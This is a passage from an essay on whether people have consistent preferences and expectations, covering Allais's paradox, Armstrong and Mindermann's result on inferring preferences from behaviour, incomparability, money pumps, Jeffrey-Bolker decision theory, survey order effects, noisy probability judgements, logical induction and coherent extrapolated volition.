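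When Leonard Savage first saw Allais's questions, he gave answers that violated his own axioms. He then laid the options out as the 100 tickets described earlier, ignored the 89 that make no difference, and asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he changed one of his original answers and felt that he had corrected an error. He may have, but he could also have become consistent by changing the other answer, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to suppose that his particular line of reasoning led to the one correct result.

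Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. He could point to a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and regrets it straight afterwards. Her regret and her general concern for her health are good evidence that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational, however her mind works. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. His example is persuasive, but partly because it is an easy case, in which the woman has a settled aim and regrets the habit that frustrates it. Joe has two inclinations and regrets neither, so he could become consistent by always putting cake first or by always putting fruit first.

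Infante and colleagues don't object to adjusting people's choices to fit a model, as long as nobody claims that the result shows what those people really wanted. Practical work can require such simplification, as when an economist mapping unemployment has to give a man with two homes a single address, or a doctor needs a consistent set of preferences the same day.

### Three explanations for a slice of cake

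Even in the easy case, we assumed that the regret shows what the woman wants and the binge doesn't. Consider a dieter who eats a slice of cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Picks what she wants most | Bring more cake |
| Weak-willed health-seeker | Good health | Picks sensibly until something sweet is in reach | Keep cake out of reach |
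| Perfectly perverse cake-hater | To avoid cake | Always picks what she wants least | Keep her from cake, and from everything else she chooses |

Watching her for longer wouldn't settle whether eating the cake was a mistake. If she throws the rest away and joins a gym, she looks more like a health-seeker, but a rational person who enjoys cake, gyms and throwing food away could behave the same way. She may tell us that she regrets the cake, but saying so is also behaviour that she may enjoy.

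Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem does not go away with more data. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what someone wants from what she does. They split the person into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. If her actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) fits her when

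p(R) = π

They assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Every possible reward function R is compatible with a person's behaviour π, because a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π gives p(R) = π for any R. A machine meant to help that person can therefore do very badly. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

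This first result is not very surprising, because many theories fit any set of data and scientists manage by choosing the simpler ones. Simplicity seems like it should rule out a theory such as "She ignores what she wants". So Armstrong and Mindermann add a preference for simple explanations, and measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Unfortunately, some of the silliest pairs are also among the simplest. Anyone who has a pair that fits can apply the planner to the reward function and get π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three pairs are barely more complex than π:

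- She wants nothing, so R is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. R is 1 for her actual action in each situation and 0 for every other, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. This is the rational cake-lover taken to an extreme.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does. R is −1 for her actual action and 0 for every other, and her planner picks the lowest reward, like the perverse cake-hater's.

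Simplicity also fails to separate the intended explanation from its opposite. Suppose we somehow find the intended pair, with the dieter's wish for health in R and her weakness for sweets in p. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new pair fits just as well, and writing it down takes only two extra minus signs. Under this description, she wants to be unhealthy but usually fails by eating vegetables, and occasionally succeeds by eating a slice of cake. A machine acting on this description would try to help her eat more cake and fewer vegetables.

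The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended pair is well above the minimum complexity. The pair has to include how strongly each bias affects her, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. They add that people have thought about human rationality for several thousand years without finding a simple way to separate goals from mistakes.

These points show that the intended pair is complicated, but so is the dieter's behaviour. If her brain contains something like a wish for health and a weakness for sugar, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both. Physicists could likewise write out the whole history of the universe and call it a law, but they do well by looking for simple laws. So the conjecture may be false. Even then, the intended pair would be no simpler than its negative, and a machine that mistook the negative for the intended pair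 would work against everything she wants.

### What else could we look at?

Besides how people behave, we know that evolution shaped them. But a creature that hated everything it did could still have survived. An animal that hates food and always does what it hates will eat just as much as one that loves food and seeks it, so natural selection favours neither. Evolution may explain why the dieter craves sugar, but it doesn't show whether the craving is one of her values or an obstacle to them. Armstrong and Mindermann also deny that people share evolution's goals, and the popularity of contraception suggests they are right.

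Examining how someone reaches a decision is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell which one she had, because to win money she would estimate her chances from the cards and call if she would probably win, whereas to flatter Bob she would estimate them from his manner and call if she would probably lose.

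Researchers would still need to know what the parts of the algorithm meant. Neurons aren't labelled the way a programmer might label a variable "probability of winning". When researchers find neurons that respond more to the rewards a monkey chooses, they naturally infer that those neurons encode how much the monkey wants each reward. This inference assumes that animals generally choose what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from the recordings.

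People make similar assumptions about each other all the time. When a friend on a diet eats cake, we can often tell whether they really wanted it or gave in to temptation, and other people tend to agree with us. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, from observation alone.

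*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case and a gloomy one for how much we would have to tell a machine before it could learn people's preferences. In the hopeful case, we tell it that people are at least weakly rational and label a few examples of bias. It can then interpret psychology papers and novels well enough to learn the rest from them. In the gloomy case, preferences and biases are too tangled for this to work. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, resembles a taste more than it resembles racial bias or hindsight bias. The machine would learn our examples but fail to generalise from them, and it could read every psychology paper and still learn only what psychologists tend to write.

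Chatbots can now discuss a friend's diet fairly sensibly, which is some evidence for the hopeful case, at least where people already agree. A commenter on Armstrong's post also suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The dieter eats cake but approves of skipping it, and the difference might reveal a bias. This helps, but someone still has to decide that what she approves of is a better guide to her values than what she eats.

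Nobody can check whether there is a utility function beneath people's mistakes without first deciding what counts as a mistake. That need not make people's preferences unknowable, and Armstrong does not think they are.

### Slightly better coffee

Even without their mistakes, people may not have a complete ranking of their options. SuperReasoner might have had no preference between cake and fruit, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such gaps are not just indifference.

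Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you than the other. Then someone gives you a slightly more fragrant coffee, which you prefer to the first. If the first coffee and the tea were equally good, you would have to prefer the new coffee to the tea as well, but often you don't. So the first coffee was neither better nor worse than the tea, nor equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

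A sceptic can reply that one of the drinks is better and you can't tell which. This is plausible for two investments, but Chang thinks that with taste, you are the authority on which you like more. John Broome suggests instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Chang herself thinks the drinks are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing two things besides better, worse and equal. The argument matters more for large decisions. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher is unlikely to make up her mind because the law firm offers another $500.

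No single utility function can represent these preferences. If the coffee and the tea both have a utility of 10 and the better coffee has 10.1, then the better coffee must be preferred to the tea. We can use a family of utility functions instead. Suppose the dieter gives fruit 8 for health and 3 for pleasure, and cake 2 for health and 9 for pleasure. She thinks health should get between 30% and 70% of the weight, but has no more precise view. At 30%, cake scores 6.9 and fruit scores 4.5. At 70%, fruit scores 6.5 and cake scores 4.1. A nicer cake, with 9.5 for pleasure and the same 2 for health, scores higher than the ordinary cake at every weight, but still lower than fruit at 70%. If we say she prefers one option to another only when it scores higher at every weight she allows, then she prefers the nicer cake to the ordinary one, but has no preference between either cake and the fruit.

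This model is still precise enough to calculate with. But anyone who insists on a single scale has to pick a weight for her, and it would be wrong to call that weight her true preference.

According to Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, when a person can't say which of two outcomes is better, machine-learning systems tend to wrongly treat her answer either as no information or as a sign that the outcomes are about equally good. Eckersley thinks she may instead be torn between aims she can't trade off. A system that allowed for this could ask for help, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal.

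### Would a money pump make her consistent?

Perhaps sensible people would fill these gaps and remove the circles in their preferences, because inconsistency costs them money. Suppose the dieter prefers fruit to cake, biscuits to fruit, and cake to biscuits, and would pay 10 cents for each swap to the food she prefers. Three swaps bring her back to the cake she started with, 30 cents poorer, and after 100 rounds she has lost $30.

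This is a good argument against circular preferences, since she would rather have cake and 30 cents than cake alone. But she could stop the losses by giving up any of the three preferences, and the pump gives her no reason to pick one over another, so it cannot reveal a ranking she already had. People can also avoid these losses without having a ranking. Infante and colleagues point out that a person who never exchanges anything cannot lose money this way, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with.

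Violating independence can also cost money. Suppose someone with Allais's pattern of preferences holds an 11% chance of $1 million and pays $1 to swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million. The draw has two stages. She has an 89% chance of winning nothing at the first stage. Otherwise she reaches the second stage with a ten in eleven chance of winning $5 million, and we offer to swap that chance for a certain $1 million if she pays another $1. If she accepts, as Savage's own answer suggests she might, she gets the $1 million she would have won without trading, but is $2 poorer. If she loses at the first stage, she is $1 poorer than if she hadn't traded.

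She could avoid this by sticking to her original plan, or by foreseeing that she would change her mind and keeping the first dollar. So this pump supports independence only if we assume that she will neither keep to a plan nor look ahead. Money pumps give even less direct support to continuity. Someone who would not risk death for any amount of money turns down many trades, but this preference doesn't lead her through a cycle of trades that leaves her poorer.

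Gaps in your preferences expose you to a milder danger. Suppose you have a coffee and 50 cents. You have no preference between this and a cup of tea, and no preference between the tea and the coffee alone. You might swap the coffee and the 50 cents for the tea, and then swap the tea for the coffee. You would then have lost 50 cents without acting against a preference. The danger is milder because you didn't have to make either swap, whereas the dieter with circular preferences wanted to make all of hers.

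In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a simple defence, which is never to choose something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the coffee and 50 cents, you refuse the coffee alone, but you can keep the tea or take something better. Refusing every swap unless you prefer what you would get is also safe, but this stricter policy can make you miss opportunities. Suppose you have only the coffee, and someone offers to swap it for tea and then swap the tea for coffee and 50 cents. Under the stricter policy you would refuse the first swap and never get the 50 cents, but Thornley's rule lets you make both swaps.

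Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and also cite Thornley, Adam Bales and Sami Petersen. They suggest that designers could build AI tools whose preferences are locally coherent, without a utility function that represents them all.

Thornley's rule does make choices depend on the past. Two people with identical tastes might both be holding tea, but only one would trade it for plain coffee, because the other used to have the 50 cents as well. Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, holds that rational choice depends only on the options still available. This principle is reasonable, but it seems a weak reason to invent a preference between coffee and tea when remembering the 50 cents would be enough.

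## Do people have fixed expectations about propositions instead?

A person who can't rank law against philosophy may still have a sense of how good it would be to get into law school, or how bad it would be if it rained on Saturday. Demski finds these expectations easier to believe in than a utility function. Together with the person's credences, they can guide choices much as a utility function does, without anyone having to rate a complete history of the universe.

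### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, in terms of quarks or whatever turns out to be basic, and a rational person's utility function assigns a number to every world. The function is also computable, meaning a program could read the description and calculate the number to any desired precision.

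People care about friendship and beauty more than about quarks, so a function like this would need to detect friendship and beauty from raw physical facts. It would also have to change whenever physicists revised their theories, although such revisions don't change how much people love their children. Someone who knew every physical fact about a factory farm might still wonder how bad it was, but there is no room for this doubt on the reductive view, on which those facts already fix the answer.

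A defender could let utility depend on coarser descriptions, such as who is alive and how they are doing. Demski later admitted in a comment that he had made the view more extreme than necessary and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration".

His objection to computability uses a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. Suppose pushing a button is worth 10, whichever day you do it, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string of digits, with 0 for each day without a push and 1 for the day you push. A program can read the digits until it finds a 1, then output 10. If you never push the button, the program reads zeros forever and never outputs −10. It can't stop early and output an estimate, because even after a million zeros the next digit might be a 1, and the two possible values differ by 20.

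Most real buttons can only be pressed before some deadline, because people die. But someone who wants an old injustice to be acknowledged one day, however long it takes, has a preference of this kind. It would be strange to call her irrational just because no program can evaluate that preference.

### Putting a value on propositions

Richard Jeffrey published the alternative in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem about it soon afterwards. In their theory a person has a credence in each proposition she considers possible, and also a desirability for it, which is Jeffrey's word for an expectation. "It rains on Saturday", "I have a picnic" and "my daughter becomes a doctor" are all propositions. If A and B can't both be true, then

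des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a woman will spend Saturday either at a picnic or in a museum, and hasn't decided which. Her credence is 0.2 that she will have a sunny picnic and 0.3 that she will have a rainy one. A sunny picnic has a desirability of 3 and a rainy one −2. The desirability of having a picnic is then

(0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × −2) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0

If the museum also has a desirability of 0, she is indifferent between the two plans. The picnic's desirability lies between those of its sunny and rainy versions, which seems hard to object to. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* that this averaging condition is weaker than the independence axiom and does not directly rule out Allais's choices.

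The sunny picnic need not be a final outcome either. Its desirability depends on who comes and what they bring, and those possibilities divide further. The division need not end in complete worlds, and Bolker's theorem assumes that it never ends, since any proposition can be split according to how some coin would land.

Leonard Savage's theory requires more than Jeffrey's, including preferences over impossible acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's theory covers only what the person thinks could happen, but it includes her own acts among the propositions. The woman therefore has a credence about whether she will choose the picnic, as if she were watching herself from outside. Steele and Stefánsson think this may be a weakness of the theory.

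### One ranking, two sets of credences

Leaving out the impossible acts has a price. Two different combinations of credence and desirability can produce exactly the same preferences, as in this example:

| Description of the woman | Chance of sun if she has a picnic | Sunny picnic | Rainy picnic | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who minds rain a little | 40% | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Optimist who hates rain | 80% | 1.5 | −6 | 0 |

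We can convert the pessimist's credences and desirabilities into the optimist's by multiplying the credence in each proposition by 1 + des/3 and dividing its desirability by the same factor. The product of credence and desirability stays the same, so averaging still works, and the new desirabilities rank everything in the same order as the old ones. The two women therefore have the same preferences, including indifference between the picnic and the museum, even though the pessimist thinks rain is more likely than sun at her picnic and the optimist thinks sun is more likely at hers.

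Suppose a friend must decide for her and has a reliable forecast that gives a 50% chance of sun. The picnic is worth 0.5 under the pessimist's desirabilities, so he should pick it, but −2.25 under the optimist's, so he should pick the museum. He can't work out from her preferences which to choose.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have settled this by offering her a coin toss between a sunny picnic and a rainy one, but she doesn't believe that a coin can control the weather. Bolker's test for credences works only between propositions that she likes equally, so it can't compare sun with rain. If she is indifferent between A and B, we add a better alternative C to each. If she is still indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, because otherwise she would prefer the option that gave C more weight. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom behind this test "is there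 because we need it".

The ambiguity disappears if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, since the multiplying factor would then be negative for some propositions. James Joyce suggested removing it by adding a person's direct judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, and Richard Bradley showed that preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains, we'll go home", can also remove it. Joyce doesn't think the original result is a defect, because he sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal exactly what someone believes. Economists who trust only choices have mostly ignored the theory, and Steele and Stefánsson think this ambiguity may be one of the main reasons.

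### Waiting to push the button

An agent of Jeffrey's kind can handle the button without reading an endless string of digits. It needs a credence that it will ever push, and a way to revise that credence as the days pass. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.1 that it never pushes and 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ that it pushes on day t, so 0.45 for the first day, 0.225 for the second, and so on. After n days without a push, its credence that it will ever push is

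0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ / (0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.1)

| Days without a push | Credence that it will ever push | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 82% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 22% | −5.6 |
| 10 | 1% | −9.8 |

Each row takes a moment to calculate, although no program could compute the utility of a whole world. If the agent can act on these numbers, it will push the button immediately, because pushing guarantees 10 and waiting offers less. Demski says this does not solve the procrastination paradox and is only meant to show how to revise expectations consistently when the underlying utility function is uncomputable.

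A reviewer whose review is published on the same page was not persuaded, and asked how often we would find an uncomputable utility function whose expectations are all computable. In the reviewer's version of the example, the button is pushed on day n if a randomly chosen computer program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can check whether today is the day by running the program for n steps. But the credence that the button is ever pushed should now equal the probability that a random program ever halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. An agent that knew how its button worked could not calculate its expectation, so uncomputability is a problem for Jeffrey's theory here too.

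The reviewer agreed that tying utility to microscopic physics is a problem, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to explain what language the propositions are in and how desirabilities change with observation. The reviewer also mentioned a rival, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function and replaces the ordinary way of taking expectations, though it has its own caveats. These are fair criticisms of Jeffrey's theory as a design for a rational agent. Demski's remark about people doesn't require such a complete theory, because he expects people's expectations to break Jeffrey's axioms anyway.

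The standard version of Bolker's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it therefore doesn't apply to the student who could have lost 150 points on his bets, over and over.

### Where would the expectations be?

Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. Every set of those combinations is a proposition, such as "yes to the first question, or no to all the others", so five questions generate about 4.3 billion propositions, and nobody has stored a number for each. Jeffrey thinks that real people's preference rankings are fragmentary too. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he describes someone who ranks one pair of propositions above their opposites and another pair above theirs, but has no view about how a member of one pair compares with a member of the other.

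Presumably, people store a few expectations and work out the rest when they need them. If so, a person's expectation about a proposition she has never considered is whatever she would work out if asked, which may depend on how we ask.

The numbers are no easier to find in the brain. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott asks what psychological reality numerical credences correspond to. Some theorists answer by comparing beliefs with each other, and others by looking at how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices. None of the monkey experiments described earlier recorded what a monkey expected of a proposition, and the monkeys had only a few kinds of juice to consider, while a person thinking about Saturday has many more possibilities. Even if we found a neuron that tracked the product of credence and desirability, we couldn't use it to tell whether the woman was an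 optimist or a pessimist about the weather, because the product is the same in both cases.

### The same proposition in different words

Jeffrey's theory attaches numbers to propositions, so two descriptions of one proposition should get the same number. In the 1990s Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people instead judge descriptions, and that the probability they give an event changes when someone spells out what it includes. For example, people assign different probabilities to a person being "a lawyer" and being "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", though the two mean the same thing (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020, *The Bayesian Sampler*). Mentioning common examples tends to raise the estimate, and mentioning rare ones tends to lower it.

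The wording can change a decision. Suppose a holiday is worth 10 if you stay well and −10 if you fall ill, and staying at home is worth 8.5. If you think there is a 5% chance of "falling ill", the holiday is worth 9 and you go. If the longer phrase "flu, food poisoning, a broken leg or anything else" raises your estimate to 9%, the holiday is worth 8.2 and you stay at home.

People can also rate a narrower event above a wider one that contains it. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", or had "n" in sixth place. They gave higher estimates for "ing", although every such word has "n" in sixth place. Words that end in "ing" are easier to think of. When people make this kind of mistake by judging "A and B" to be more likely than A, psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy.

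The order of questions also affects people's answers. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 that asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in their country. In that poll, 78% said they were dissatisfied, rising to 88% when pollsters had just asked about George W. Bush's performance as president. The satisfaction question is about how good things are, so it is closer to an expectation in Jeffrey's sense than most questions in this field. Moral opinions shift too, according to *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, which attributes the effect to thoughts and feelings that one question stirs up and that carry over to the next.

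### Does a question create its answer?

The order of survey questions can affect people's answers, which could not happen if the questions only revealed opinions people already had. Some psychologists have therefore used the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring one thing can disturb another, without needing to claim that neurons are quantum computers.

A favourite example is a poll that asked about 1,000 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and whether Al Gore was, half of them in each order. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* pictures a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The chance of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, and giving the answer turns the arrow to point along it. Suppose that "Clinton is honest" lies at 0 degrees, "Gore is honest" at 30 and the arrow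 at 60, with each "no" at a right angle to its "yes". If we ask about Gore first, the chance of a yes is 75%. If we ask about Clinton first, the arrow moves to 0 or 90 degrees, and the chance of a yes for Gore falls to 37.5%. (Real order effects are much smaller than this.)

The model predicts that, whatever the angles, the share of people who answer both questions the same way, with two yeses or two noes, will be equal in both orders. In the example it is 75%. Zheng Wang and colleagues tested this on survey data in 2014, and a follow-up by the same group, *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, describes the support as "surprisingly strong". A review from July 2026, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, reports that the prediction also holds in perception and memory tasks, and concludes that order effects are not biases to correct.

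That conclusion goes too far. The simple model has trouble explaining why people repeat their answers. A person who says that Clinton is honest, then answers the question about Gore, would presumably say again that Clinton is honest. In the example, the model gives only a 62.5% chance that she does, because the question about Gore has moved the arrow. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the conventional theory cannot combine order effects with stable answers of this kind without modification. Even if the modified theory works, it describes how answers depend on each other and doesn't show that someone's opinion of the country is better after thinking about the president than before.

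### Coherent beliefs with noise

The evidence so far suggests that people have no stable expectations, but a group of psychologists interprets much of it differently. They think people's beliefs may obey the laws of probability, or something close to them, even though the numbers people report do not.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), propose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but sometimes misread a case. If someone misreads 5% of cases, her average estimate of an event with probability P is

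0.95P + 0.05(1 − P) = 0.9P + 0.05

So estimates of small probabilities are too high on average, and estimates of large ones are too low. An event with a probability of 30% gets an average estimate of 32%. If we split it into three parts with a probability of 10% each and ask about them separately, each part gets an average estimate of 14%, and the three estimates add up to 42%. This is one kind of unpacking effect, and it requires no change in what the person believes.

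Noise also produces conjunction fallacies. Suppose A has a probability of 30% and "A and B" has 27%, and a person's estimates vary around the true figures with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She will then rate "A and B" above A about 42% of the time. This explains why the fallacy is more common when B makes A very likely, since the two probabilities are then close together. When people's average estimate is higher for "A and B" than for A, the account needs the extra assumption that they misread more cases for "A and B". If they misread 5% of cases for A and 10% for "A and B", true probabilities of 5% and 4% become average estimates of 9.5% and 13.2%.

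The best evidence for the account comes from sums in which the noise should cancel. One such sum adds a person's estimates for A and for B, then subtracts their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". Under probability theory, the result is zero, and misreading at a constant rate doesn't change the average because it adds as much as it subtracts. Costello and Watts found that people's averages were close to zero, which would be unlikely if their beliefs had no order.

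### Knocking down a coconut

Zhu and colleagues think the distortion may be sensible. They imagine someone at a village fair who wants to know her chance of knocking a coconut off its stick with a ball. She remembers or imagines one throw, and it succeeds. If she went by frequency alone, she would conclude that she could never miss. But she has only one sample, and Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, reckoned that more than 25,000 were needed for "moral certainty" about a probability.

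On their account she starts with a mild assumption that a wide range of probabilities are possible, and estimates

(successes + β) / (samples + 2β)

where β measures the strength of that assumption. With β = 1, she gives herself a 2/3 chance of hitting the coconut, 2/3 of hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 of hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, and they add up to 1. She has given up some consistency in exchange for an estimate that is usually more accurate than certainty.

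With more samples, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Eight samples and β = 1 give an average estimate of 0.8P + 0.1, the same as someone who misread 10% of cases. An advantage of the sampling account is that it also suggests why wording matters, because a person who reads "tax, corporate, patent" starts her search for lawyers in a different place. *The samplr package*, a 2026 paper on software for simulating such models, adds that they can reproduce how an earlier choice pulls a later estimate towards it or pushes it away.

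Other findings fit too. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes the prediction that repeated estimates should vary most in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that people with more coherent estimates also tended to be more accurate, and showed that sampling could explain both this link and why earlier studies had not found it.

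The accounts do less well in a large test described in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). Shortly before the 2020 American election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 people for 78 judgements each about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win. If people only misread cases or hedge towards the middle, their estimates for an event and its opposite should still add up to 100% on average. The participants systematically broke this rule, even when they gave both estimates in the same block of questions. A model that combines sampling with quantum probability predicted their answers better than Zhu and colleagues' model. Imannezhad and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and it followed the rule almost perfectly.

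People may still have coherent beliefs underneath, but these effects make them harder to recover. If the errors were purely random, we could ask someone the same question many times and average the answers. Repetition doesn't remove the effects of wording or order, because asking about "a lawyer" a hundred times only gives a precise answer to that form of the question. We could average over different wordings, but then somebody has to choose which wordings to include.

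Zhu and colleagues think that the brain takes samples without representing probabilities. If so, the credence we recover would be the answer a person would approach if she could keep sampling forever, which is already an idealisation of her. Also, participants in these experiments mostly judge how likely things are. Perhaps people judge how good a career in law would be by imagining a few versions of it and averaging, but that would need separate experiments.

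### Credences that are not single numbers

So far we have assumed that a coherent person would have exactly one credence in each proposition. Jeffrey denies this. Suppose someone's credence is 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. The laws of probability require her credence in "A and B" to be between 0.1 and 0.3, but they don't determine an exact value, and Jeffrey thinks she need not choose one. He represents her beliefs by the set of all probability functions that fit the opinions she does have. Philosophers call such credences imprecise.

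Her expectations then become imprecise too. If a bet costs 2 and pays 10 when A and B are both true, its expected value ranges from −1 to 1. She has no fixed expectation about whether the bet is worth taking, just as the dieter with no precise weight for health had no fixed ranking of fruit and cake.

The statistician I. J. Good objected that nobody's beliefs have the sharp boundary that a set of probability functions has. He proposed using sets of probabilities over probabilities, then sets of those, and so on, hoping that the vagueness would matter less at each level. Jeffrey accepted the objection but saw no need for so many levels.

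### Hearing a voice on a record

Someone could accept all this and still hope that a person revises her beliefs by a fixed rule. The usual candidate is conditioning. When she becomes certain of some evidence E, her new credence in any hypothesis should equal her old credence in it given E.

Jeffrey illustrates the rule's limits with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare, and you know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with each about equally likely. When you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises to 0.9. You have good evidence, but you couldn't put it into a sentence, and you wouldn't recognise the sentence if someone else wrote it down. So there is no E to condition on. People recognise their friends' faces and the smell of familiar food in much the same way.

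Jeffrey offers a more general rule for such cases. Suppose that you also wonder whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh. You think this 90% likely if he is Olivier and 10% likely if he is Gielgud, and hearing the voice changes neither figure. Your credence that he loved her was 0.5, and it becomes

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

This is correct only if the voice doesn't change those two conditional credences. It would change them if the reader sounded lovesick. The rule also can't establish that 0.9 was the right response to the voice; it only updates your other beliefs to fit that change.

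Jeffrey came to call his position radical probabilism. On this view, beliefs can change without any certain evidence, and each updating rule is appropriate only under conditions that the person has to judge for herself. Demski, who credits Jeffrey with the main ideas in his post, also takes up this part of the theory. He thinks people can reasonably trust a good process of thought before they know where it will lead, while remaining open to criticism of the process. This makes it harder to treat expectations as fixed facts, because we would need to know how someone ought to revise them, and she may not know that herself.

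### Learning by thinking

People also change their minds without seeing or hearing anything new. You might give a credence of 0.1 to the claim that the millionth digit of pi is 7, then work it out and become certain that it is or isn't. The standard theory can't represent this change, because it requires a rational person to be certain of every mathematical truth already.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a theory of how such credences could improve. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each contract pays $1 if a certain statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's credence in that statement. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices and must decide quickly. A reasoner satisfies the theory if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If about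 a tenth of the digits of pi were 7, but contracts on individual digits being 7 kept selling for 30 cents, some trader could make unlimited profits by betting against them. So the prices have to move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits more accurately.

The theory, as *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes it, lets you revise your expectations however you like, as long as they are not too easy to exploit. Demski would replace the utility function with an uncertain quantity that the market estimates. He says his position rests more on logical induction than on Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. This approach suits people better in one respect, since it allows a reasoner to be inconsistent for a while and improve.

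It doesn't make the reasoner wise, however. Suppose waiting to push the button brings some benefit, provided that you do push it eventually. Demski points out that a logical inductor could put it off forever, because every day it might believe that it will push the button later, and no finite number of days could prove it wrong. Its beliefs would be perfectly coherent, but it would end up with the −10. He thinks that people could strongly object to a machine that behaved like this, and that somebody would need a way to give it feedback. The reviewer remained unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem of the button.

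Questions about value may be harder still for such a market. A contract on a digit of pi pays out once someone has computed the digit, which is how bad traders lose money. No agreed calculation would settle a contract on whether a career in philosophy is better than one in law. Traders could still make money from a person who priced the same career differently under two descriptions, but not from one whose prices were consistent and who cared about the wrong things.

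## Why define values by what people would think after long reflection?

If someone can be consistent and still care about the wrong things, we need a way to decide what the right things are for her. Unless we want outsiders to decide, the natural judge is the person herself, once she has had time to think. People regret many choices they made in ignorance or in a hurry, and often say afterwards that they never really wanted what they chose. This suggests defining a person's values as whatever she would want on reflection. Her preferences and expectations need not be consistent today, because she could resolve the contradictions as she reflects.

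*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is about what goal to give an extremely powerful AI. It uses the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. If we know this and hand him box A anyway, we have done what he asked but have hardly helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

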